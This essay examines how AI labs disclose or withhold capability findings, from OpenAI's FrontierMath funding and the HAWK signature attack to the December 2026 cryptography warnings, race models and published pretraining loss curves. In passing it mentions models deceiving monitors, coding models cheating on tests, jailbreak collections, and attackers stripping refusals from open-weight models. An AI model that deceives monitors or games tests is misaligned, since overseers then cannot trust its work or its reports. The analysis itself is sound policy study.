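### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

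A lab can also influence how the public sees a finding by paying for the test. Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard and mostly unpublished mathematics problems, in November 2024. The following month, OpenAI reported that its o3 model had solved over 25% of them, while no other model had solved more than about 2%. The public did not learn until then that OpenAI had funded the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

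Epoch AI explained the arrangement in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* in January 2025. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It also had the solutions, except for a set of 50 still in preparation, for which it would get only the questions. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's permission to reveal OpenAI's role. Epoch AI had asked for that permission before the November announcement and received it shortly before OpenAI presented o3. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known that an AI company was paying, although the contract allowed Epoch AI to tell them that much.

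Critics worried that OpenAI might have trained o3 on the answers. There is no good evidence that it did, but Epoch AI had only a verbal promise that it would not. Access to the answers is useful even without training on them. A lab that can run a test whenever it likes can try it on many experimental versions of a model and keep whatever raises the score, much as Meta could on Chatbot Arena.

The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored only about 10% when Epoch AI tested it, according to a TechCrunch story that BusinessGhana reposted. OpenAI's figure of "over 25%" could still have been accurate, because OpenAI had said the previous December that it came from a setting with a great deal of computing power per question, and the released model used less. But a customer who remembered that figure would have expected too much of the product, and correcting that impression took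 a tester with its own access to the problems.

OpenAI's motive for keeping its role quiet is unclear. It may have wanted the test to look independent, or to keep competitors from learning that it was investing in mathematical reasoning. The timing of its permission to disclose the role fits either explanation, since o3's results had already revealed the investment by December.

Epoch AI admitted that it should have been more open and promised to tell future contributors and the public about sponsors and their access to data, which it has largely done. On its page for *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, it discloses that OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it, and links to a conflict-of-interest statement. Epoch AI also lists its larger donors, including Coefficient Giving, which gave $70,000 in March 2025 to improve FrontierMath.

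OpenAI still has privileged access, and disclosing the funding did not make the problems easier to check. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a corrected version of the benchmark after finding errors in 42% of the problems. It fixed 135 and removed 12, which left 338. The errors had lasted for a year and a half, while companies and journalists quoted the scores, probably in part because outside mathematicians could not see the problems to check them. But if Epoch AI had published the problems, models could have learned the answers in training.

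### Withheld safety research

Labs also keep some of their safety research private. Much of this research contains capability findings, such as how well a model can deceive a monitor. The post *On closed-door AI safety research* calls it "safety hoarding" when a lab withholds important safety work for commercial reasons.

It proposes several reasons why a lab might withhold results. If customers will pay for reliability, a technique that makes a model more reliable is worth keeping from competitors. A lab that expects stricter laws may want to be the only one ready to comply. If a lab publishes a safety technique that costs too much to use, people may ask why the lab isn't using it. And a paper that describes a problem without a solution is bad publicity.

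Competitive advantage is perhaps a weaker reason to withhold safety research than it looks. A lab gains a reputation for safety by showing people its work, so secrecy reduces the advantage it hopes to protect. The argument holds better for techniques whose benefits customers can notice for themselves, such as one that makes a coding model cheat less often on its tests.

The evidence comes mostly from employees. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work went unpublished and that it should release more. Steven Adler, another former employee, said he had met resistance when trying to publish research that drew attention to extreme risks. Leo Gao, who worked at OpenAI at the time, said the company published most of its research on such risks, but that he might be better than most colleagues at ignoring pressure. Two Anthropic researchers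 described a fairly free system in which teams weigh the value of a paper against the work of writing it.

These accounts make it fairly certain that labs have unpublished safety research, but they provide much less evidence about why it goes unpublished. The post makes the same distinction and suggests that ordinary explanations probably account for most of it. Writing a good paper takes weeks that a team could spend on the next model. Much safety work consists of small engineering improvements that no conference would accept. Some research should stay private for a while, including methods for defeating a released model's safeguards and early results that might cause a false alarm.

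A record of what happened to finished papers would help distinguish these explanations. If teams rarely write up their work, the cause is probably lack of time. If they write papers and the company's lawyers or communications staff reject them, commercial or legal motives become more likely, especially if the rejected papers contain nothing an attacker could use. Labs could show this record to an auditor in confidence.

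A parallel with the self-driving car industry makes the commercial explanation more plausible. The post cites interviews by Sandhaus and colleagues (2025) with self-driving car workers, who regarded safety knowledge as a competitive advantage and were reluctant to share crash data. But a self-driving car company can't sell rides until it has shown that its cars are safe enough, so safety knowledge gets it to market sooner. AI labs have faced less pressure of that kind, so they should have less reason to withhold it.

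### Sharing through the Frontier Model Forum

Labs can also tell each other things that they don't tell the public. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 all its members signed a voluntary agreement to share certain information, which the Forum described in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. It covers three kinds:

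- flaws in models, such as ways around their safeguards
- threats, such as attempts to break into or manipulate a model
- "capabilities of concern", meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make weapons, mounting cyberattacks or acting autonomously

The agreement lowers the cost of disclosure in Verrecchia's sense. Members may use what they receive only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving tests and safeguards. The Forum also created legal protections for intellectual property and against breaches of competition law. The latter matter because regulators tend to be suspicious when the largest firms in an industry exchange information in private. The agreement protects a firm less when it shares a capability finding than when it shares a flaw. A company can promise not to copy a rival's technique, but its managers can hardly ignore the rival's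 new capability in their planning once they know about it.

In February 2026, the Forum reported in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* that members had shared information of the kinds covered and used it to make their models safer. Its examples were security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and improved safety protocols, none of which is a capability finding. Members may have shared capability findings too, but the Forum gave no figures, and outsiders have only its own account of the results. SpaceXAI, one of the five developers with the most computing power, is not a member, though the Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier companies.

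In May 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* argued that firms stop sharing information when they fear that doing so will lead to penalties, lawsuits or a loss of competitive advantage. It therefore recommended that sharing information should not trigger a duty to report to regulators. This suits the Forum's members, who would rather not have more reporting duties. It also fits the disclosure model, which predicts that a firm will withhold its strongest results if it expects a regulator to act on them. The drawback is that six competing companies could then know about a dangerous capability without anyone who can hold them to account knowing about it.

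## When does publishing a finding help attackers more than defenders?

A lab that withholds a finding for safety reasons expects publication to help attackers more than defenders. Whether that is true of a given finding depends mainly on how long defenders need to protect themselves and how long attackers would take to discover the same thing on their own.

### Information hazards

The usual name for the problem, "information hazard", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. As Bostrom (2011) defined it in *Information Hazards*, it is a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause harm. Three of his types apply to capability findings:

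- a data hazard, where specific details are dangerous, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen
- an idea hazard, where a general idea is dangerous even without the details
- an attention hazard, where the danger lies in pointing people towards something they could already have known

A lab that publishes transcripts of its model breaking into software creates a data hazard. Announcing only that the model can do this avoids the data hazard but may still create an idea hazard.

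Knowing that something is possible can help an attacker decide how to spend money. Suppose, with invented numbers, that searching for a weakness costs $2 million and finding one would be worth $10 million. An attacker who sees a 10% chance of success expects a return of $1 million, less than the search costs, and doesn't try. Then a lab announces that it has found such a weakness, without revealing its method. The attacker now puts the chance at 50%, expects a return of $5 million, and starts looking.

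AI models may need similar encouragement. Anthropic published some of the prompts its researchers used in a cryptography project, and Willison (2026) quotes a complaint in one of them that models "tend to think it is impossible to solve so they don't try". An attacker who knows a weakness exists can tell the model so, but an attacker who doesn't know could lie, so news of a weakness probably matters more for persuading people to pay for the search.

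### What decides who gains

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) set out the main factors that determine whether published research is more useful to attackers or to defenders: who can use the knowledge, whether a fix exists, how fast the knowledge and the fix spread, and whether attackers would have made the discovery anyway.

In "The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe argued that AI researchers had borrowed too much from computer security, where disclosing a flaw often favors defense. The maker of a web browser can send a patch to most users within days, but only once it knows about the flaw. Other fields lack such a quick remedy.

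| Finding | Is there a fix? | How long the fix takes to reach most people |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in a web browser | Yes, a patch | Days or weeks |
| A weakness in widely used encryption | Yes, if a sound replacement exists | Years |
| A model's skill at helping to design a pathogen | Only partial ones, such as vaccines | Years, if ever |

If a lab publishes a capability finding, such as that its model is good at finding software flaws, vendors have nothing to patch because the lab has not named a flaw. Labs restrict access to the models with the strongest cyber abilities partly so that defenders can use them to find and fix flaws before attackers do.

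### A worked example

Suppose a lab discovers a weakness in a widely used encryption method. "Exposure" is the number of months in which attackers have a working attack and defenders have not finished replacing the method. All the numbers in this example are invented.

- If the lab publishes everything, attackers have a working attack after 2 months and defenders finish after 18.
- If the lab says nothing, attackers must rediscover the weakness themselves, and defenders finish after 36 months, as they had already planned.
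- If the lab issues a warning without the method, defenders hurry and finish after 24 months. Attackers need only half as long as under silence, because they know there is something to find.

If independent rediscovery takes 12 months, exposure lasts 16 months (18 − 2) with full publication, 18 months (24 − 6) with the warning, and 24 months (36 − 12) with silence.

| Months to independent rediscovery | Full publication | Warning without method | Silence |
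|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | **16** | 22.5 | 33 |
| 6 | **16** | 21 | 30 |
| 12 | **16** | 18 | 24 |
| 18 | 16 | **15** | 18 |
| 30 | 16 | 9 | **6** |

Full publication is best if rediscovery takes less than 16 months, a warning is best if it takes 16 to 24 months, and silence is best if it takes longer. A warning is better than silence if it saves defenders more time than it saves attackers. Here it saves defenders 12 months and saves attackers half the rediscovery time, so it is better than silence only if rediscovery takes less than 24 months.

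This count treats every month of exposure as equally bad, which makes the warning look worse than it should, because publishing the method lets many more people use it. Suppose ten groups could exploit a published attack but only two could rediscover it. If rediscovery takes 6 months, multiplying months of exposure by the number of groups gives 160 for full publication, 60 for silence and 42 for the warning. On these numbers, full publication is never the best choice, however soon the two groups would have rediscovered the attack.

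Counting months of exposure also understates the harm of silence. The NSA, the American agency that breaks foreign codes and protects the government's own, warned in a press release that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Replacing the encryption doesn't protect messages that someone has already copied. In the bottom row of the table, silence leads to only 6 months of exposure, but an attacker who had been recording traffic could then read 30 months of old messages too. For secrets that must last for decades, how soon defenders finish replacing the encryption matters most.

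### How soon would attackers find it themselves?

Nobody knows how long others would take to rediscover a particular finding. One guide is how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, are behind the best closed ones. An attacker can run an open-weight model with no company watching for misuse, and can train it to stop refusing harmful requests.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) puts the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. If either figure is used as the rediscovery time, the warning in the example beats silence by about nine months or more.

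The true time could be longer than either estimate. Both concern general or cybersecurity skills, and finding a weakness in cryptography is closer to research mathematics. Raschka compared open models with closed ones that the public can use, but a lab may make its discovery with a more advanced, unreleased model. An attacker also needs computing power, a promising target and someone who can tell a real result from a mistaken one.

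Attackers could also catch up sooner by routes other than open-weight models. A government may have its own codebreakers, or steal a lab's model or its results. A rival lab with equally good models may not need to catch up at all.

### The attack on HAWK

In July 2026 Anthropic published nearly everything about an attack it had found on HAWK, a digital signature scheme. Digital signatures are used to prove who produced a file and that nobody has altered it. NIST, the American standards agency, was considering HAWK as one of its standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers.

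Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how its researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to find an attack that significantly weakens HAWK. They also improved on known attacks against a deliberately weakened version of AES, a very common cipher. Neither result affected production systems. Finding the HAWK attack took the model about 60 hours and cost about $100,000.

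Checking the finding took longer, with two researchers needing nearly a month to become confident that it was correct, according to The Hacker News (2026). HAWK's designers helped verify it. Anthropic then announced it on NIST's public forum and released its code and prompts. *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (Wetmore, 2026) notes that the designers had withdrawn HAWK by 3 August. Wetmore, who writes for the security vendor Entrust, considered this good news because the public evaluation of candidates had worked.

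Publishing was an easy choice here because nobody depended on HAWK. Attackers had nothing to attack, and defenders only had to avoid adopting it. If Anthropic had withheld the finding, NIST might have approved a weak standard, which organisations would have spent years installing and more years removing.

Some risk remained, because the prompts and the news of success might encourage people to try the same approach on cryptography that is in use. But other researchers were already publishing evidence that models could do such work. The Hacker News reports that eight days earlier a group from Anthropic and several universities had released CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 tasks. The five models they tested broke 65–86% of the schemes in its easier tier and between six and twelve full-strength schemes in the harder one.

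### The December 2026 warning

The next disclosure concerned cryptography in everyday use. On 2 December the NSA urged operators of classified and military systems to move to post-quantum cryptography at once. In a joint statement with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the White House's cyber office, it also said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, but that these did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat", as Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds*.

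In its accompanying guidance, the NSA told operators to find and remove several methods, including some that secure websites and cryptocurrencies. It did not say that anyone had broken them. Eight technology companies, among them Apple, Google and Microsoft, endorsed the call to move faster.

Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and said that NIST's post-quantum standards were unaffected. They also moved up the replacement of their own systems, which had been several years away, to the first half of 2027.

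| | HAWK, July 2026 | Cryptography in use, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who helped decide or check before the public heard | HAWK's designers | The US government |
| What the public got | The attack, code and prompts | News that weaknesses exist |
| Who can check the result | Any competent cryptographer | People whom the labs or governments brief |
| Remedy | Drop the scheme | Replace cryptography across the internet |

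Withholding the method was reasonable in December. A replacement existed but would take years to install, and in the meantime a published attack might have helped many criminals and governments.

Coordinated disclosure means telling those who can fix a weakness before telling the public. It works best when one company can write the fix. Here, many organisations must each change their own systems, and there are too many to warn in confidence, so the government eventually had to warn them publicly.

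The warning could perhaps have come sooner. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the labs and the administration had been discussing the matter privately since the summer. In the worked example, defenders finish a month later for every month a warning is delayed. Some of the delay was probably unavoidable, since the labs had to make sure they were right, and VandeHei says the NSA's warning came earlier than even the companies had expected.

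### The reported request to pause research

The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research. Faisal (2026) writes in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* that the NSA also wanted them to limit any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency.

VandeHei wrote that the administration had asked the labs to pause, that it was unclear whether they all did, and that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the work. Alspach (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Confirm Cryptography Risk*, relays a Reuters report that Google had largely halted such research in November and that Anthropic had been in a "holding pattern" since October.

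Reuters also reported that the NSA was considering whether to require security clearances for sensitive work and to see significant findings first. Such a policy would be similar to the NSA's voluntary review of cryptography papers in the 1980s, but stricter.

On 8 December the NSA disputed the reports of a requested pause, at least in part, and said it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). Anthropic and OpenAI did not mention a pause in their joint statement. The reports rely largely on unnamed sources, so the details may be wrong, but several news organisations are unlikely to have all mistaken ordinary consultation for a request to stop.

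The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner, made the best-known case against a pause. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports careful disclosure of discoveries that threaten systems in use, particularly when defenders need time, but she distinguishes this from slowing discovery itself. People trust cryptography because experts have spent decades openly trying to break it, and she argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few labs. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, and Anthropic and OpenAI, which cited her article, also have an interest in continuing their research, but these interests don't weaken her argument.

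The disagreement is about how an adversary is most likely to get an attack. If the adversary will discover one independently, a pause in the United States only gives defenders less warning. The short lag of Chinese open-weight models gives this view some support. If the adversary is more likely to steal an attack, a pause helps because there would be no result to steal.

Restricting the work to a small team, as the NSA reportedly asked, might reduce the risk of theft without ending the research. It would also leave academic cryptographers even less able to check what the labs find. If the NSA saw findings first, it would learn of weaknesses before most of the people who need to fix them. Because the agency's work includes breaking codes, it might prefer to exploit some of those weaknesses for a while.

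### What outsiders could verify

Outsiders had fairly good evidence that the labs had found something real. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the discovery new and valid. The NSA had briefed the Centre, so its confirmation was not wholly independent, but the Centre has its own experts and does not sell AI models. The labs' new deadlines are also evidence, since replacing a large company's cryptography in a few months is expensive.

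Outsiders did not know which algorithms were affected, how badly, or how much computing an attack would need, so they had to trust the official assurance that there was no immediate threat. VandeHei's account is consistent with that assurance but much less comforting. He reports that the labs had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

Outsiders also could not check the capability finding itself, because they could not tell how much of the work the unreleased models did, how much their researchers guided them, or how many attempts failed. With HAWK, readers could at least study the prompts.

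The missing dates also matter because two labs found weaknesses separately. If they found the same ones, the time between their discoveries would directly measure how long rediscovery takes among the best-equipped developers. A gap of a few weeks would be a strong reason to move fast. The labs may have feared that the dates would help adversaries work out which models or events were involved. They could have deposited a cryptographic fingerprint of their write-ups, which would let them prove later what they had known and when, without revealing it now.

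### What the vague warning cost

Experts had to guess what the agencies' notices meant, and their guesses differed. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed and told people to assume that RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the two main methods that secure web traffic, were affected. He then backed off and advised people to follow the NSA's guidelines, as Shostack (2026) recounts in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*.

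*What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) compared the methods the NSA listed for removal with those it still allowed. It concluded that the smaller elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than experts had believed, while RSA might do as a stopgap. *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (Hurst, 2026) was less confident, because the NSA had already recommended the same choices in earlier guidance. Hurst thought the public wording could not show which of them was right.

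The timing made the confusion worse, because on 30 November Anthropic had published theoretical work on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) presented the NSA's advisory as following from that work. The labs said three days later that the two were unrelated. Until then, a reader could have concluded that the weakness was in the recommended replacement.

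NIST did little to clear this up. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, security and privacy researcher Soghoian (2026) notes that the agency named no algorithms in its only statement, on 3 December, and did not seem to address the private disclosures. He understands that the experts who know the details are sworn to secrecy and risk being cut off if they talk. He fears a rushed replacement, which would cost more than a planned one and could take important systems down.

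After the warning, bitcoin, which relies on elliptic curves, hit a two-year low, according to Constantin (2026), in *Prince*, though prices have many causes. Within hours of the warning, someone also moved the contents of four bitcoin wallets, untouched since the network's first year, to more secure addresses. Moving them was closer to a benefit, since people at risk are supposed to act on a warning.

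The best defense of the vague warning is that, as Hurst points out, organisations should move to the post-quantum standards whichever older method is weak, so the advice did not depend on the missing details. But few organisations can replace everything at once, and knowing which method was weakest would help the rest decide what to replace first.

The agencies could have named the affected algorithms and still withheld the method. If Valsorda guessed right, attackers could read his analysis as easily as defenders, so official confirmation would only have made them more certain about where to spend their money. If he guessed wrong, organisations that followed him may have replaced the wrong thing first.

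## Does telling rivals and the public how capable models are make competition more dangerous?

A finding that is no use to criminals can still change how rival labs behave. A lab that learns it is slightly behind may skip safety tests to catch up, while a lab that learns it is far ahead may feel able to slow down. In some theoretical models, publication makes the race between labs more dangerous, and in others it makes the race safer. The best real example is an exchange of data between OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026, which is too recent to show which models are right.

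### A model of an AI race

The best-known model comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Several teams compete to build a powerful AI. Each has a capability, *c*, that it can't change during the race, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

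How much a team minds losing depends on its enmity towards the others, *e*, which also runs from 0 to 1.

| Outcome | Payoff to a team |
|---|---|
| It wins and there is no disaster | 1 |
| A rival wins and there is no disaster | 1 − *e* |
| Disaster, whoever wins | 0 |

At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers losing as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have *e* = 0.8, the leader's capability is 0.2 higher than the follower's, and both know it. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.5. If the follower accepts defeat, its expected payoff is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. If it cuts its own safety to just under 0.3, it wins the race and its expected payoff is almost 0.3, so it chooses to cut safety.

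The leader can prevent this only by reducing its own safety to 0.25. The follower then expects 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 from losing, and to win it would have to cut its safety below 0.05, which would leave it no better off. So the leader wins at that level, and the chance of disaster is 75%. In general, the leader can keep a safety level equal to its lead divided by *e*, up to 1. With a lead of 0.8, it could be completely safe.

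### What knowledge does in the model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman then varied what the teams know. They gave each team a random capability between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. When *μ* is large, capability affects the result more than cutting corners does. For two teams with *e* = 0.8, the average chance of disaster is as follows.

| What each team knows | Winner's safety level (at most 1) | Risk if *μ* = 1 | Risk if *μ* = 2 | Risk if *μ* = 4 |
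|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, not even its own capability | *μ* / 2*e* | 38% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | *c* / (1 + *e*) | 63% | 27% | 7% |
| Both capabilities | lead / *e* | 59% | 35% | 19% |

The paper concludes that teams become more dangerous as they learn more about one another and about themselves. Complete ignorance is the safest state in the table, but no publication rule could bring it about, because labs test their own models. Publication can move labs from knowing only their own capability to knowing their rivals' as well. That nearly triples the risk when *μ* is 4 and slightly reduces it when *μ* is 1.

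The difference arises because knowing a rival's capability can make a team either less safe or safer. A strong team that doesn't know how capable its rival is will usually assume it is well ahead and give up some of its advantage for safety. If it learns that the rival is close, it stops doing this. But a team that learns it has a big lead can become safer. Which effect is larger depends on *μ*, which nobody has measured for real labs.

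Several other assumptions make the model's race more dangerous than a real one might be. The race has a single prize, whereas AI companies release new systems every few months and share the market. The teams can't make agreements, and no government can step in. Safety work always slows a team down, although in practice some of it also makes a product more reliable.

One assumption works in the other direction. The model assumes that learning a rival's capability teaches a team nothing about how to build a better AI. In practice, rivals can learn from a capability finding which line of research is worth funding, and this can help them catch up.

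### When a small lead doesn't guarantee victory

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager dropped this assumption in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023). In their model, higher capability and lower safety raise a team's chance of winning but don't guarantee it. They conclude that information about capabilities can reduce the risk as well as raise it, depending on how decisive small advantages are.

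If a small advantage decides the race, a team that learns it is almost level with its rivals can gain a lot by cutting safety slightly. When luck matters more, the same cut only slightly improves the team's chance of winning, so learning that the race is close tempts it less.

Frontier AI has so far looked more like the second kind of race. Labs often overtake one another, and open-weight models have stayed within months of the leaders. This could change if AI comes to do most AI research. In *Total research transparency would be nice*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) warns that a small initial lead could quickly become an overwhelming advantage if capabilities grow steeply enough. News of a close race would then be most dangerous around the time the public has the most reason to want it.

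### The case for telling rivals and the public

Bostrom returned to the question in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He thought openness about safety techniques and a developer's goals was probably good, but that openness about source code, scientific results and "possibly" capability might make the competition so close that no team could win if it used a safety method that slowed it down. He was less sure that openness about capability would have this effect than openness about code, even though he had helped write the paper that argued against disclosing capability.

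One argument for publishing is that rivals often misjudge each other's capabilities when they can't see them. In the late 1950s, many American officials believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built more of its own partly for that reason. By 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had only a few.

The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* may be uncertain, but they are never systematically wrong. Suppose instead that *e* = 0.8 and the leader is ahead by 0.4, but both teams believe the lead is 0.2. The leader then chooses a safety level of 0.25 instead of the 0.5 its true lead would allow, and the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 75%. Publishing accurate results would correct this mistake, but a lab that publishes only its best scores could cause it by appearing closer to the leader than it is.

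Publication also lets people outside the race respond. In the earlier example, the leader has a true lead of 0.2. If a government requires both teams to have a safety level of at least 0.6, the follower can no longer win by going lower, so the leader can raise its own level above the requirement, to almost 0.8, and still win. The risk falls from 75% to about 20%. But a government is unlikely to pass such a law unless it knows roughly how capable the models are, and it can't enforce one without some way to measure them.

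Labs that agree to a limit also need shared measurements. Without them, no lab can check whether the others are keeping to the limit, so each can only trust them.

### Total research transparency

The most complete version of this argument is in *Plan A*, a 2026 proposal by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*. *Plan A* proposes that the United States and China regulate frontier AI jointly, in an arrangement that would depend on what the group calls total research transparency. Cotra, who works at METR, supports the idea in principle. As Cotra describes it, everyone could see anything that an AI researcher can see, including training code and model designs, and could run any experiment that a researcher can run. Model weights and customer data would stay protected.

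This goes far beyond publishing capability findings, but Cotra's reasons also apply to those findings. Under present norms, outsiders must say in advance which facts they need and why, so they are unlikely to discover a danger they haven't thought of. If everything were visible, they could look first and decide later what matters.

Disclosure would also make compliance easier to check. A rule could be fairly vague, because many experts would notice if a company broke the spirit of the rule. Cotra thinks researchers at competing companies would be the best checkers, since they have the most relevant expertise and a strong incentive to catch a rival. *Racing to the Precipice* treats rivals' knowledge of each other only as a source of danger, but its model includes no rules that a rival could help enforce.

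Cotra accepts that the plan faces large obstacles, because governments would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable intellectual property, and the United States would have to surrender much of its lead over China. She expects a more limited system that relies on outside auditors, though she thinks anything less than full transparency would make it harder to know whether AI systems are trustworthy.

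The race models also suggest that sharing methods closes the gap between teams as well as revealing it. If all the labs could copy the leader, none would have a lead that gave it time for safety work. *Plan A* avoids this problem by having governments ban or slow dangerous work. Without that power, total transparency could produce the close race that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman feared, so it is a poor model for a lab deciding alone what to publish.

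### OpenAI publishes its loss curve

OpenAI gave its rivals an unusually good view of its progress on 22 November 2026, when its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The paper reports the pretraining loss of the company's base models since GPT-3.5. A base model has learned to predict text but has not yet gone through reinforcement learning (RL), the later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers.

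OpenAI reported the loss as log-perplexity. To calculate it, as Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains, a tester takes a text that the model hasn't seen and looks up the probability the model gave to each token (a word or part of a word) that actually came next. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities:

loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

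OpenAI measured its models' loss on code from its own codebase. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, which means they typically gave the correct token a probability of 37% and 40%, respectively. A model with a loss of about 0.76, or a probability of 47%, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70, or a probability of about 50%.

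Pachocki acknowledged that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but judged that the industry's urgent need for shared safety measures outweighed this. He wants labs to adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and to promise not to pass each limit until they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough.

Competitors probably learned something useful from the post. Raschka called it rare transparency and welcomed it as evidence from a closed lab that pretraining is still worthwhile. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, then began to fall quickly with GPT-5.3. This gave any rival unsure about spending more on pretraining a reason to do so and a target to aim for, much as news of a discovery can encourage an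 attacker.

### How fast is the loss falling?

Two days later, METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the data for 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. A drop of 0.1 that would take four and a half years at the old rate would take less than eight months at the new one.

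The factor of seven is uncertain. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR puts it between about four and ten, depending on how one fits the trend. Only a few of the 13 models date from after February. Mowshowitz relays the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small. It is also unclear whether OpenAI corrected for a change in how its models split text into tokens.

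The training data could also matter. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. They chose not to rank these models by their loss on one fixed text, because the models had learned from different data. If OpenAI recently put more code into its training data, its models would predict OpenAI's code better without necessarily being better at everything else.

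Two general measures of capability, one from METR and one from Epoch AI, show no matching acceleration. Techkoll reports one possible explanation, from a preliminary note that three METR researchers published on 5 December. Models also differ in how well they use extra output, such as long written reasoning, and getting better at this can raise benchmark scores while the loss hardly changes. OpenAI's models may have improved mainly in this way before 2026 and more through pretraining since.

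The curve is good evidence that pretraining at OpenAI sped up in 2026, and weaker evidence that overall capability did. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham discuss what further data would help to interpret it, and Raschka wants to see the same losses plotted against the computing power used for training. That would show whether OpenAI had found better methods or just used more computing power. Competitors would learn this too, and might value it more than the loss figures.

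### Anthropic's curve and its objections

Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December. In the accompanying article, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), called Pachocki's post a valuable contribution and said he was "responding in kind". He also argued that loss alone would make a poor limit.

His main objection is that loss doesn't account for RL. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists some of the figures he used, which compare the loss of OpenAI's models with their scores on a general capability index.

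| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than either, yet it scores 12 points below o3. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also have nearly equal losses but score 130, 133 and 140.

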